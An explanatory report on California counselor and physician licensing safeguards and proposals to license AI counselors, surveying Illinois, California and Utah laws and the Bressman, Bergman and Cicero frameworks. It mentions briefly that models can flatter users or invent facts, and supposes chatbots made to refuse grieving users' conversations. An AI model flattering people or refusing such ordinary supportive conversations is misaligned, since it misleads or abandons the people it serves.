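# Supervised practice, provisional licenses and other professional safeguards as models for certifying AI counselors

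## How counselors and physicians earn and keep a license

A professional license is a government's permission to practice an occupation. In the United States, the states issue licenses, usually through boards that set the entry requirements, investigate complaints and can revoke a license. Counselors, psychologists and physicians all take written exams and work for a long period under practitioners who are responsible for their work. Once licensed, they can still face complaints, lawsuits and review by colleagues, and they must renew their licenses periodically. Since 2025, researchers and state officials have been asking whether some of these safeguards could be used to certify AI systems that do work similar to counseling.

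The exam is the easiest safeguard to apply to software, but probably the least informative for a regulator. Bressman (2026), a health policy researcher who favors licensing AI, wrote in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that "passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark," because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter its users or behave unpredictably in real use. If so, the other safeguards would have to provide most of the protection.

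According to Bressman, medical licensing emerged in the late nineteenth century in response to unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies, and reformers standardized medical teaching after the 1910 Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, showed how much it varied. Licensing for counselors came much later. California's ban on practicing professional clinical counseling without a license took effect on January 1, 2010, according to LegalFix's *Section 4999.30* (2019).

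### From degree to license in California

California's Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses professional clinical counselors, along with marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers and educational psychologists. A future counselor starts with a master's or doctoral degree of at least 60 semester units. The degree includes a practicum, a placement in which the student counsels real clients under supervision. The board's *Handbook For Future LPCCs* lists a minimum of 280 hours of face-to-face counseling for the practicum. According to the digest of *SB 775*, a California bill, students must average one hour with a supervisor for every five hours of counseling. Practicum hours don't count toward the larger total required later.

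After graduating, the student registers with the Board as an associate. This registration is California's version of a provisional license, which lets a newcomer practice under supervision. The Board takes fingerprints and checks for a criminal record. An associate must work as an employee or a volunteer, may not open an office or take payment directly from clients, and must tell clients that he or she is unlicensed and supervised.

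Associate counselors in California then complete 3,000 hours of supervised practice, working with real clients under a licensed practitioner who reviews their work and answers for it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Important Answers to Frequently Asked Questions for Associate Professional Clinical Counselors* (2025), at least 1,750 of the hours must be direct counseling, and up to 1,250 can be other work, such as writing notes, giving psychological tests or attending training. The Board credits at most 40 hours a week. At that pace an associate could finish in 75 weeks, but a second rule requires at least 104 weeks of supervision, apparently to ensure that the experience is spread over time.

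A week counts toward a license only if the associate spends an hour with a supervisor, alone or with one other associate, or two hours in a group of no more than eight. An associate who does more than ten hours of counseling in a week at one workplace needs twice as much supervision, so 25 hours of counseling there requires two hours of individual supervision or four in a group. The supervisor learns about most sessions from the associate's account and notes. Supervisors may watch sessions or review recordings, but only if they think it appropriate and the client consents in writing. The supervisor is still responsible for the quality of the work and must monitor the associate's assessments, diagnoses and treatment decisions. Counseling software has an advantage over a person here, because its developer could in principle keep a transcript of every conversation.

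Associates take a state exam on law and ethics while they are already seeing clients. Under the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' 2025 guidance, they need only have attempted it to renew their registration each year. They take the national clinical exam after the Board has approved all 3,000 hours, so a California counselor has worked with clients for at least two years before taking it. The Board's current list of steps, *Licensed Professional Clinical Counselor*, keeps the same hours, weeks and order.

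A bill that became law on September 27, 2026 lets supervised hours count for seven years instead of six, and lets associates renew their registration six times instead of five (CalMatters, *AB 1598*, 2026). *Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a Board memo written before the bill passed, also listed an end to the yearly exam attempt among the bill's changes.

Candidates who pass the clinical exam can get a full license and practice independently. Touro University Worldwide's *How to Become a Counselor in California* estimates that the whole path takes four to six years after a bachelor's degree. Counselors must renew the license every two years, which requires a fee and 36 hours of continuing education, including six in law and ethics. The Board audits a sample of licensees to check whether they took the courses. Figures in *Enforcement Update* (Beaver, Hall and Castleberry, 2026) show that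 in each of the four professions the Board regulates, more than a third of licensees with completed audits failed. Many of those who failed had not answered the Board's letters.

### Complaints, discipline and probation

Once a counselor practices alone, the Board depends heavily on other people to report trouble. Beaver and colleagues counted 3,050 consumer complaints across the Board's professions in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, up from 2,340 the year before. Staff closed 1,039 complaints without an investigation and 1,710 after one. They referred 19 to the state Attorney General, the step toward formal charges, and issued 18 citations.

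Convictions led to five times as many referrals as complaints did. The Board received 956 conviction cases in the same year and sent 95 of them to the Attorney General. One likely reason is that a conviction comes with court papers, while a complaint about a private session may rest on one person's word against another's. Employers' reports have the same problem. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Statistical Report on 805 Reports* for 2025 includes two allegations that associate social workers engaged in sexual misconduct with a client, and the Board closed both for insufficient evidence. The small number of referrals therefore doesn't show how many of the 3,050 complaints had merit.

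When the Board finds a violation, it can revoke the license or let the person keep working on probation. Probation means conditions that a board puts on an existing license as discipline. In late 2025 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2025) had 139 people on probation. The guidelines in force since July 1, 2026, which appear in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), require everyone on probation to file quarterly reports. They also let the Board add conditions to suit the case, such as psychotherapy, remedial courses, drug testing or a supervisor. A counselor can't wait out probation by not working, because the time stops counting after 30 days or more without practice. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2022) explained that nobody can complete a period of supervised practice while not practicing. The Board publishes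 its disciplinary actions online.

A provisional license implies no wrongdoing, whereas probation follows a finding that someone broke the rules. People often confuse them because either can put a practitioner under a supervisor. Every new counselor in California holds a provisional license and is supervised because nobody has yet seen them work. Associates with provisional licenses can also be on probation, since the disciplinary guidelines apply to them too. Job titles add to the confusion because a "licensed mental health counselor" holds the full license in Indiana but the provisional one in New Mexico. Similarly, a new software system with no track record and one that has already harmed someone may both need supervision, but for different reasons, and a regulator would want to know different things before lifting it.

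### The physician's route, and what exams miss

Physicians go through much the same stages. They earn a degree from an accredited medical school, pass national exams and spend years in residency, which is supervised hospital work in a specialty. Each state issues its own medical license, but state boards rely on fairly similar requirements that national bodies oversee.

For physicians, the main additional check is the hospital. A medical license is so broad that a psychiatrist's would legally cover surgery too. Hospitals check a physician's training and record (credentialing), then grant permission to perform particular services there (privileging). They can suspend that permission without waiting for the state. Colleagues also examine one another's cases (peer review). A comparison of human and AI licensing from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, treats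 these hospital checks as separate from the license's scope of practice, meaning the services, clients and degree of independence that the license permits. A counselor who opens a solo practice has no hospital to provide this second check.

Suicide risk shows why the professions require supervised practice as well as exams. California requires every applicant for the counselor's license to complete six hours of training in suicide risk assessment, and an exam can establish whether a candidate knows which questions to ask. But most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked, as the psychiatrist Thomas Insel wrote in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026). A candidate who asks the right question will therefore often get a false answer. Supervisors can learn whether the candidate notices that something is wrong, and what he or she does next,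 only from work with actual clients.

Each of the other safeguards has a similar gap to fill:

| Safeguard | Counselor in California | Physician | What an exam leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised practice | 280 practicum hours, then 3,000 hours over at least 104 weeks | Clinical training in medical school, then residency | Judgment and conduct with real people, including people who withhold facts |
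| Provisional license | Associate registration | Limited or training license during residency | How to contain a newcomer's mistakes before anyone knows how good the newcomer is |
| Institutional checks | Employer's oversight and reports | Credentialing, privileging, peer review | Fitness for a particular service in a particular place |
| Renewal | 36 hours of courses every two years | Continuing education; periodic tests to keep specialty certification | Whether knowledge has gone out of date |
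| Complaints and discipline | Investigation by the Board, probation, revocation | The same from a medical board, with a report to a national data bank | Misconduct after licensing, when no supervisor is present |

Malpractice suits also give practitioners a financial reason to be careful and injured clients a way to get compensation. So far, this section has described what the safeguards are meant to do. Whether supervised hours or continuing education improve care is an empirical question, and requiring many hours is not evidence that they do.

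### What a license protects

In law, a license can reserve a title, an activity or both. Title protection stops unqualified people from calling themselves, say, a professional clinical counselor. Practice protection stops them from doing the work, whatever they call themselves. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) sorts the common forms of regulation this way: a license protects both title and practice, a certification protects only the title, and a registration is a condition of practicing but reserves no title. (California's "registration" of associates is something else, a provisional license under another name.)

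In California, nobody may practice professional clinical counseling or use the counselor's title without a license, according to the statute in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). In Canada, protection varies by province. Ontario and Quebec reserve both the title and the activity of psychotherapy, while Prince Edward Island, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick protect only the title, according to the Canadian Counselling and Psychotherapy Association. Where only the title is protected, an unlicensed person can use the title "coach" and offer much the same conversations. Protecting the practice closes that gap, but lawmakers must then define the activity and decide whom to exempt. California, for instance, exempts clergy, and its 2026 law rewrote the criteria for that exemption.

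### AI counselors, systems and versions

Software makes the activity harder to define. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarizes the April 2026 version of SB 903, a California bill on AI in psychotherapy. That version defined "psychotherapeutic communication" as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioral health concerns. The definition covered a broad range of activity, including offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress, but its limit on settings arguably excluded a teenager typing to a chatbot in bed.

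An AI counselor is an AI system that holds conversations meant to ease a person's emotional or mental health problems, whatever its maker calls it. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Slingshot's Ash. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT also counts whenever someone turns to it for emotional support, even though its maker does not sell it as health care.

In a February 2026 survey, one in ten US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A RAND study reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had sought such help, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. Most of these young people told nobody, so there may be no adult who could notice bad advice or complain about it.

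A regulator would also need to define what it is licensing. A system is the model together with its instructions, safety filters and escalation rules, which determine when it directs a person to human help. One part can make up for another's failure. Insel recounts in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences newsletter that when Slingshot examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians found 80 high-risk ones that the product's separate safety filter had missed. In 77 of those, Ash had still given an appropriate crisis response. Testing the filter alone would have made the product look worse than it was, and the filter would have gone unexamined in a test of the model alone.

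A version is one fixed state of all these parts. If the developer changes the model, the instructions or a filter, that creates a new version, and a regulator has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Regulators rarely face that question with human counselors, because the associate who finishes the 3,000 hours is recognizably the person who started them. Slingshot's safety comparison covered ChatGPT 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which OpenAI had released within half a year, about a quarter of the time California takes to supervise one associate.

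## What current law says about AI that counsels people

Like licensing laws, some state laws on AI counselors protect a practice and others protect only a title. Illinois allows only licensed people to practice therapy, which excludes software. California and Tennessee forbid companies to present an AI system as a licensed professional. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires their suppliers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, from 2025, bars companies from claiming that AI can provide professional mental health care and from offering systems programmed specifically to provide it.

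By late 2026, at least five states had laws aimed at AI that counsels people. Published counts disagree, partly because one state can fit several categories. California, for example, has a rule about titles, safety rules for chatbots and a new limit on what clinics may hand over to AI, but its governor vetoed the bill that most resembled the Illinois ban. Whether someone lists California as banning AI therapy depends on which of these measures they count.

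### The Illinois ban

Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, after both chambers passed it unanimously, according to Southern Illinois Now. The act, published by the Illinois General Assembly as *Public Act 104-0054*, contains two main prohibitions. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including over the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, generate treatment plans without their review and approval, or interact directly with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication."

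The act defines therapeutic communication in much the same words as the April version of California's SB 903, and likewise limits it to clinical or professional settings. Its examples include reflecting a client's feelings, suggesting strategies, working on goals and giving feedback on behavior. The definition also covers simple reassurance, which requires no clinical training. A clinic's scheduling bot might technically break the law by telling an upset client that it was sorry to hear about a bad week.

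Therapists may still use AI for work outside the conversation. "Administrative support" covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. "Supplementary support" covers keeping records and therapy notes, finding referrals, and analyzing anonymized data if a professional reviews the result. The therapist remains fully responsible for the software's output. Before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must receive written notice of its purpose and consent to its use. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

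A therapist in Illinois can have AI draft a treatment plan and then approve it, but can't have AI hold a conversation with a client and then review the transcript. Part of the reason may be that a therapist can correct a bad plan before the client sees it, but by the time anyone reads a transcript, the client has already heard the bad advice.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. After a hearing it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't specify whether violations are counted by product, client or conversation. If each conversation counted as a violation, a hundred of them could cost a company up to $1 million.

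### The case for banning

Supporters of the Illinois act mainly cited the quality of care. In Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, the department's secretary, Mario Treto Jr., said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs" that draw on the whole internet and produce harmful responses. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity" in a statement that Southern Illinois Now carried.

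Illinois also aimed to protect the jobs of its behavioral health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Professional bodies and unions have sponsored several of the California bills. They know the work better than most legislators do, but they would lose income if software could replace their members. That conflict of interest is a reason to ask for evidence for their safety arguments, though not to dismiss them.

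The evidence they cite mostly concerns AI that nobody supervises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of California's vetoed bill, describes overreliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, and chatbots whose supposedly therapeutic advice led to tragic outcomes. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) mentions chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists. These are good reasons to act against false claims and unsupervised products, but we can learn much less from them about an AI counselor whose conversations a psychologist reads and takes responsibility for.

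A ban also doesn't increase the number of therapists. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, which cited the shortage as one reason people turn to chatbots. Padilla saw the shortage as a reason for protection, but it could equally be a reason to find out whether a supervised AI counselor would be better than what those people use now.

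### Does the ban stop supervised research?

The main objection to the Illinois approach comes from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. It argues that the act may stop a licensed psychologist from supervising an AI counselor even in a study, but does not cover coaches or general-purpose chatbots. If that is right, Illinois has blocked the arrangement with the most oversight but not those with the least.

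The text of the act largely supports the point about psychologists. A psychologist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, and the act makes no exception for supervision, client consent or research. Its only exceptions are religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that don't purport to offer therapy. The act doesn't define "clients," so researchers could argue that study volunteers aren't clients. I doubt that argument would reassure a university's lawyers if the AI system were treating volunteers for depression. Tests with simulated clients should be legally safe, since nobody receives therapy.

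The wording may also make a study run entirely by computer scientists easier to defend than the same study with a psychologist in charge. The prohibition on unlicensed therapy covers services offered "to the public," and a small study that selects its participants arguably isn't offering anything to the public. The prohibition on letting AI talk with clients has no such limit, but it applies only to licensed professionals. Lawmakers who wanted more clinical oversight probably did not intend this result.

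It is also unclear how the act applies to psychiatrists, because its definition of a licensed professional ends with an exception for physicians. Read literally, this would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy to the public. More likely, the legislature meant other laws to govern physicians. If so, a psychiatrist might be free to supervise an AI counselor even though a psychologist is not.

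The objection is weaker for coaches. The act defines therapy to include any service provided to "improve" a person's mental or behavioral health, and it has no specific exception for coaches. A human or software coach that promises to relieve anxiety seems to fall under the ban, but one that promises confidence or better habits probably doesn't, even if many of the conversations are the same. Software is also unlikely to qualify as peer support, which the act limits to "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction.

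R Street seems to be right about general-purpose chatbots. Whether a service counts as therapy under the act depends on its purpose, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can say it is for writing, coding and many other tasks. The maker of a product closer to therapy can rely on the exception for self-help materials. The law firm HeplerBroom advised clients to make sure that any company supplying AI for self-help doesn't claim to provide mental health services or therapy. To comply with the ban, some companies may therefore only need to change how they market a product, not how it talks with users.

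### California's veto and the law it passed instead

California came close to adopting a law like Illinois's. As introduced in January 2026, SB 903 would have reserved therapy for licensed professionals and barred them from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. Its sponsors included the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Senator Padilla said in a press release that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals, but "it cannot be the professional itself."

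The bill changed a good deal on its way through the legislature. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) shows that the final version would have:

- limited AI to administrative and supplementary support in psychotherapy
- required notice and consent before AI recorded a session or screened people for therapy
- prohibited anyone from advertising psychotherapy that a companion chatbot provides
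- let AI make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result

SB 903 was looser on this point than the Illinois act, which prohibits AI from detecting emotions even when a professional reviews the result. But TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of a "clinician bottleneck" (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). If a clinician must approve each decision, the software can serve only as many people as the clinician has time for, and it loses most of its advantage in a shortage of clinicians. Any scheme for supervising an AI counselor has to deal with this problem.

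The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which would have enforced the bill against counselors, took the position "support if amended" on the July version. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the same version records a neutral position. In the final votes, the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The history in LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records the veto but gives no reason for it, and TechNet's opposition doesn't establish that Newsom shared its view.

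Another bill, AB 1979, became law on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored it, and it covers health care generally. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) describes the version the legislature passed. That version bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct or supervise unlicensed staff in performing one. The second rule prevents a clinic from having AI make the clinical decisions and an unlicensed employee relay them to patients.

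Psychotherapy requires a license in California, so a clinic can't leave it to software alone. But the word "independently" in AB 1979 seems to leave room for an AI counselor that works under a licensed practitioner, an arrangement Illinois forbids. AB 1979 regulates places that provide care, so it probably doesn't cover a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

### Rules about titles and disclosure

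The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, extended the state's existing rules against words or letters that falsely imply a health care license to cover AI. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), the bill's author, explained that it would let licensing boards and law enforcement act when a chatbot passes itself off as a nurse, doctor or psychologist, a deception that Tennessee's law also addresses.

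Such rules are relatively easy to enforce because an investigator can screenshot a chatbot claiming to be a psychologist. But they don't regulate the quality of its advice, and they leave the same gap for chatbots as for human coaches.

Utah's 2025 House Bill 452 sets more detailed rules for how a product works. It applies to generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help manage mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell identifiable health information or use what people type to target advertising at them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

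The law also gives suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of practicing without a license. To use it, a supplier must file a policy with the state and follow it. The policy has to involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, and it has to include testing, before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human would. This is a demanding standard on paper, and close to what a license might require. But filing is voluntary and the supplier does the testing. (Utah's pilots, in which the state suspends rules for a single product, are a separate program.)

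### Products that never claim to be therapy

Most of these laws depend on what a company claims or intends, so they miss many of the chatbots that people actually use for support:

| Law | What brings a product under it | A general-purpose chatbot used for support |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban (2025) | A service provided to diagnose, treat or improve mental health | Probably outside |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Therapist-like conversation, plus a claim or a reasonable belief that it can help with mental health conditions | Arguable |
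| California AB 489 (2025) | Implying a health care license | Inside only if it implies one |
| California AB 1979 (2026) | Use by a clinic, health facility or physician's office | Outside when people use it on their own |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Being a companion chatbot | Inside if it can sustain a relationship with the user |

A license for AI counselors would have the same gap if it applied only to products that claim to offer therapy. It could even widen the gap, because a company facing years of supervised testing could drop the word "therapy," call its product a companion and keep the same users. Only companies that were candid about what they were selling would remain under supervision, and many of the one in ten US adults who use chatbots for emotional support would not benefit.

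SB 243, which Padilla also wrote, instead regulates what a system does, whether or not it claims to offer therapy. It covers companion chatbots, meaning roughly those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. These chatbots must disclose that they aren't human and follow safety rules when someone shows signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, and their operators must report how they handle such cases, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*.

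California went further for minors in September 2026 with SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale adds that two other new laws make California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a framework for independent organizations to audit AI. Such an auditor could in principle examine a chatbot outside any licensing board's authority.

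A full license would be hard to attach to the same trigger. Almost any chatbot will comfort a user who says that a parent has died, and a rule that treated this as counseling would require a license for nearly all of them. Makers might then make their chatbots refuse such conversations, which could leave a grieving person worse off. It seems more workable to apply a few duties, such as crisis response and honest disclosure, to every chatbot and to reserve licensing for systems that take on someone's treatment. Someone would still have to decide when months of supportive conversation had become treatment.

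### The FDA's position

Federal law on medical devices has a similar gap. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely from the maker's claims. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. A company can therefore sell a chatbot for "stress management" without FDA review, but it would need the agency's authorization to sell the same chatbot as a treatment for depression. The FDA revised its guidance on these general wellness products in January 2026 and kept the basic distinction.

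In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had not authorized any by then. It had cleared some apps that deliver prepared exercises, such as Rejoyn, which adults with depression use alongside medication. Those apps are easier to evaluate because the developer knows in advance everything they can present to a patient. A trial can sample only a small part of a generative system's possible output.

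Even if the FDA authorized an AI counselor, its maker would still have to comply with state law. The FDA decides whether a company may market a device for a particular use, while states decide who may practice a profession. The Illinois act has no exception for FDA-authorized devices, so an Illinois psychologist could not let one counsel clients unless a court ruled that federal law overrode the ban.

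## Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Between November 2025 and August 2026, two groups of American researchers and a policy institute proposed AI licenses modeled on those of clinicians. All three proposals focus mainly on medicine. They agree that an AI system should work under supervision before it works alone, but differ on who should issue the license and whether it should go to a model, a system in a particular clinic or a company.

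The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists two conditions: a state statute must authorize the system to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill covers only prescribing, so it would not apply to AI counselors. It also leaves states to decide what evidence to require before authorizing a system. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in mid-2026. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* lists no cosponsors. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

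### A license for the model

*Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a 2025 viewpoint in JAMA Internal Medicine by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, starts from that bill. In their view, letting AI practice independently "may still be a stretch," but clinicians already use language models for diagnosis and treatment, and the FDA's device rules don't suit such broad tools.

Under the proposal Trang (2025) described in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the developer would apply for a license for the base model, the general model that clinics and other companies then adapt. The model would first undergo technical tests for each claimed competency. It would then complete a supervised pilot, a kind of residency, in a nationally accredited "implementation center," a health system with experience in AI.

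The license would define the model's scope of practice and how closely a clinician must supervise each function, much as states do for physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each hospital would then decide which licensed functions to allow, and could switch the model off if its results fell short. The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report how the model performed with patients. A "digital board" would handle complaints. According to Penn LDI, the board could put a model on probation, require a patch or revoke the license, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models.

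Bressman and colleagues would prefer to give all this work to a new federal licensing board. As a fallback, they would divide it among existing bodies, with the FDA assessing models before release, selected health systems running the pilots, and state medical boards handling discipline. Under either plan, a developer wouldn't have to apply to each of the 50 states.

The weak point is the choice to license the base model, because clients talk to a whole system, and the Slingshot review described earlier showed how much the other parts can matter. A hospital's own checks might catch a badly adapted system, but nobody would run such checks for a person who downloads a counseling app at home.

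### A federal office

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorsed the licensing approach, but for systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Their main reason is the shortage of physicians. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI which only assists clinicians can't make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians, because each physician can take on only so many more patients. He concluded that only largely unsupervised systems would add capacity. Bergman's group uses this bottleneck argument to justify a demanding license, while TechNet used a similar one to oppose California's SB 903.

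Bergman gave the example of an AI system providing primary care at a rural health center that has lost most of its physicians. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients at the center while clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a license for a defined scope in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. The license would last one or two years.

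Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services to run the scheme. Developers would fund it through fees, as drug and device companies partly fund the FDA. The office would draw on the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programs when setting its standards.

This license applies to a system in a particular place. Bergman gave the reason in a comment on a White House executive order about reviewing powerful models before release, saying that the review happens "at the model layer, but clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." The same criticism applies to licensing a base model. Bergman's approach seems better for counseling, although it would require far more licenses and reviews.

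Federal certification would bind the states, but Bergman would leave them in charge of scope of practice and supervision. A federally licensed AI counselor would still be illegal in Illinois if the state's ban on AI therapy is a rule about scope, but federal law would override the ban if it is a judgment that AI isn't competent to counsel. It's hard to tell which it is, so Congress would have to settle this in the statute. Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, noted that Congress dropped two attempts to override state AI laws, including a ten-year moratorium. Meanwhile, the states introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026 and had enacted 33 by the end of July, according to figures in Tanner (2026), *States split on regulating AI in medicine*.

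### The Cicero Institute's state license

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, has written a bill that states can adopt without waiting for Congress. It published *The AI Medical Services Act* in January 2026 and a revision, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in August. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced early versions, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). ALEC, an association of state legislators, posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* for its members to debate, with almost the same text as the August version.

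Here the licensee is a company. Class A covers services that rely on the state's authority over medical practice instead of FDA clearance, and Class B covers services that the FDA has cleared. Class C, the one for AI counselors, covers therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis, based on an existing diagnosis, a referral or a "patient-identified condition." Someone who told a chatbot "I think I'm depressed" would presumably qualify under the last of these.

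Each license also carries an autonomy level. L0 is for exempt products whose makers want a license anyway, for example to bill insurers. L1 is for advice in critical or urgent situations. At L2, the system acts while a licensed person supervises it and can step in. At L3, no human needs to look at individual cases.

Supervision at L2 could be very light, because the supervisor only has to be able to intervene. Utah's draft law of November 2026 is stricter. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. An AI counselor that replies within seconds could easily meet the L2 standard but hardly ever Utah's.

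Every new company would start with a provisional license for at least two years, unless the state agreed to convert it sooner. During that time the state could cap the number of patients, confine the service to certain counties or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions. To earn a full license, the service would have to do at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty.

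The caps on numbers and location have a large exception. Patients could use the service despite them if they had a severe condition, lived in a shortage area or couldn't get timely care from a human, provided they gave informed consent and had a physician's referral or attestation. These patients have the most to gain, but a cautious supervisor would keep people with severe conditions away from a new practitioner.

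The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and 90 more to decide, with an extra 30 if the company's data collection needed a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would get a provisional license automatically after swearing that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. That license would last until the state decided, but no longer than 90 days.

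The August revision also weakened the record-keeping rules. In January, Cicero required companies to keep an unaltered copy of every version for two years, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and its instructions, so that investigators could replay a case. The August text exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's language model. Many AI counselors run on another firm's model, so the exemption would cover the part that writes their replies.

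| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | A new federal board, or existing federal and state bodies together | A new federal office | The head of the state's licensing division, with an advisory board |
| What gets the license | A developer's base model | A system, for a defined scope in a particular setting | A company that runs a clinical AI service |
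| Entry test | Technical tests for each competency | At least the human median on medical licensing and relevant specialty exams | Published benchmarks based on a prudent human clinician |
| Supervision | Pilot in an accredited center, then rules for each function | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Provisional license, normally two years or more; case review if the state requires it |
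| Renewal | Annual retests and performance reports | Every one or two years, with monitoring | Annual performance reports |
| Who pays | No payer named in the outline | Developers, through fees | Companies, through fees; temporary state money at the start |

### What a counseling version would need

Under Cicero's act, some AI counselors might not need a license. The act exempts "advisory" AI for preventive, chronic and non-critical conditions, and its definition of advisory includes therapeutic suggestions made directly to a user who then decides what to do. Much of what counselors say fits that description, so the maker of a chatbot for long-standing anxiety could argue that the chatbot only makes suggestions and is therefore exempt.

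A chatbot could also lose the exemption in the middle of a conversation. The act classifies a condition by how the patient appears at the time and requires an L1 license for advice that people rely on in a critical or urgent situation. If a user who had been talking about stress at work mentioned a plan for suicide, the chatbot would then need a license that its maker had never applied for. The drafters evidently had hospital patients in mind, since the first sign of a critical condition on their list is "physiologic instability." A counseling version would do better to license the whole service according to the most serious situation likely to arise.

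Tests of counseling would have to replace Bergman's medical exams, though it is doubtful how well any exam measures an AI's ability. Good performance is also harder to define in counseling than in medicine. Reviewers can compare a prescription with a guideline, but two good therapists may answer the same client differently. Even medicine has no agreed passing mark. In Tanner's article, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer."

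The supervised period would need a different measure too. Bergman counts patients, which makes sense when a clinician can judge most cases after a visit or two. Some risks in counseling, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, may take months to appear, so a thousand first conversations would reveal little about them. A counseling version should count completed courses of treatment and set a minimum period, as California does for its associates.

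Both academic proposals depend on hospitals or clinics to check the system locally, but many people use AI counselors at home, with no institution involved. A regulator could require every licensed product to be offered through a clinic or group practice. That would provide a local check but exclude some of the people who now turn to chatbots because they can't get into a clinic. The regulator could instead license products that reach the public directly and check them itself.

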